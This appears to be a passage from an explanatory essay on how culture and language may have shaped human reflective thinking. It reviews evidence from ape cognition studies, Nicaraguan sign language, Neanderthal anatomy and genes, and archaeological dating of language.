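Suppose 100 people have a useful habit, such as asking themselves how they know something. If each passes it on to an average of 0.9 people in the next generation, about 12 people will have it after 20 generations, and it will eventually disappear. If each passes it on to an average of 1.1 people, about 670 will have it by then. A slight improvement in how well people teach or copy therefore determines whether a species keeps losing such habits or accumulates them. The accumulated habits might include ways of thinking that no individual would have invented alone.

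There is some evidence that culture can lead people away from a way of thinking they share with apes. Daniel Haun and colleagues studied how apes and people remember where something is. Chimpanzees, bonobos, gorillas and orangutans went by the surroundings, and so did German four-year-olds. Dutch eight-year-olds and adults went by their own left and right, as Dutch speakers usually do when talking about space. In a Namibian community whose language describes places by the landscape, older children and adults still went by the surroundings. But the Dutch adults differed from apes in which method they preferred, and had not acquired a capacity that apes lack.

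The psychologists Michael Tomasello and Hannes Rakoczy went further, suggesting that a child who grew up alone on a desert island would have cognitive skills not very different from those of other great apes. Nobody can test this, since even the homesigners grew up around other people. Clive Wynne and Johan Bolhuis, in their reply to Penn and colleagues, also thought that cultural evolution may have mattered much more than genetic evolution to human thinking.

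Culture cannot be the whole explanation, though. Chimpanzees raised among people can learn symbols but do not acquire a human language, whereas deaf children in Nicaragua created one with no fluent signer to teach them. Humans must therefore inherit something that makes them unusually good at learning from others or at building a language together. That inherited difference could be modest, and culture could enlarge it.

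If declarative metacognition arose this way, humans could also differ from one another in whether they have it. People would inherit a readiness to acquire it, but, like reading, it would need no gene of its own. Someone who never had the necessary conversations might lack it. Dorsch's 2026 account, in which people learn from one another to question their beliefs, is one version of this view.

### When people began to speak

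If language produced reflection, then reflection cannot be older than language. To use this as a test we would need dates for both.

Speech leaves no fossils, and most of the throat is soft tissue. A Neanderthal skeleton from Kebara Cave in Israel, about 60,000 years old, includes a hyoid, the small bone that anchors the tongue. It is much like ours, which suggests that Neanderthals could make a wide range of sounds, but not that they had words. A signed language would leave even less trace.

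Genetic evidence is not much more informative. People with one damaged copy of the gene FOXP2 have severe difficulty with speech, and Neanderthals had the same version of its protein as we do. So at least one requirement for speech was probably in place before the two lineages separated, more than half a million years ago. Another protein, NOVA1, does differ between living humans and Neanderthals. In 2025 researchers at Rockefeller University reported that mice given the human version made different calls, but this does not show what the change did in people.

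Another genetic argument uses the family tree of human populations. In 2025 Shigeru Miyagawa and colleagues combined studies of how early populations divided, and put the first major division at about 135,000 years ago. Every population today has language, and all languages are broadly similar in structure, so the simplest explanation is that the capacity for language existed before the division. That makes 135,000 years ago the latest likely date for the capacity, which may be much older. The argument doesn't date the first use of language, and the Nicaraguan children show how quickly people with the capacity can go from scattered gestures to a language.

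To date language, archaeologists look for objects that depended on shared meanings. People in Africa were making shell beads more than 100,000 years ago and engraving patterns on pieces of ochre not long afterwards. It is hard to see how such customs could have spread without language, but this is only a plausible guess. Some researchers therefore date language to around 100,000 years ago or a little earlier. Others, including Dan Dediu and Stephen Levinson, argue that something like modern language goes back to the common ancestor of humans and Neanderthals.

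Mélissa Berthet and colleagues reported in 2025 that wild bonobos combine calls in ways that depend on what each call means, and that in some combinations one call modifies another. If so, the ability to build larger meanings from smaller ones, which language relies on, may also be older than the human lineage, although bonobos combine only a few calls at a time.

None of this evidence shows when metacognition evolved. Procedural metacognition is probably far older than any proposed date for language, as the monkey experiments suggest. Neither bones nor known genes reveal declarative metacognition. A bead may show that its wearer cared how others saw them. A toolmaker who turned a flint over and struck it again had noticed a mistake, but chimpanzees also correct themselves when they use tools.

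The earliest clear evidence of reflection is an Egyptian text, about 4,000 years old, in which a man and his soul argue over whether life is worth living. People had already been able to speak for well over 100,000 years by then, so we cannot tell from the text whether they began to reflect as soon as they had language or much later.
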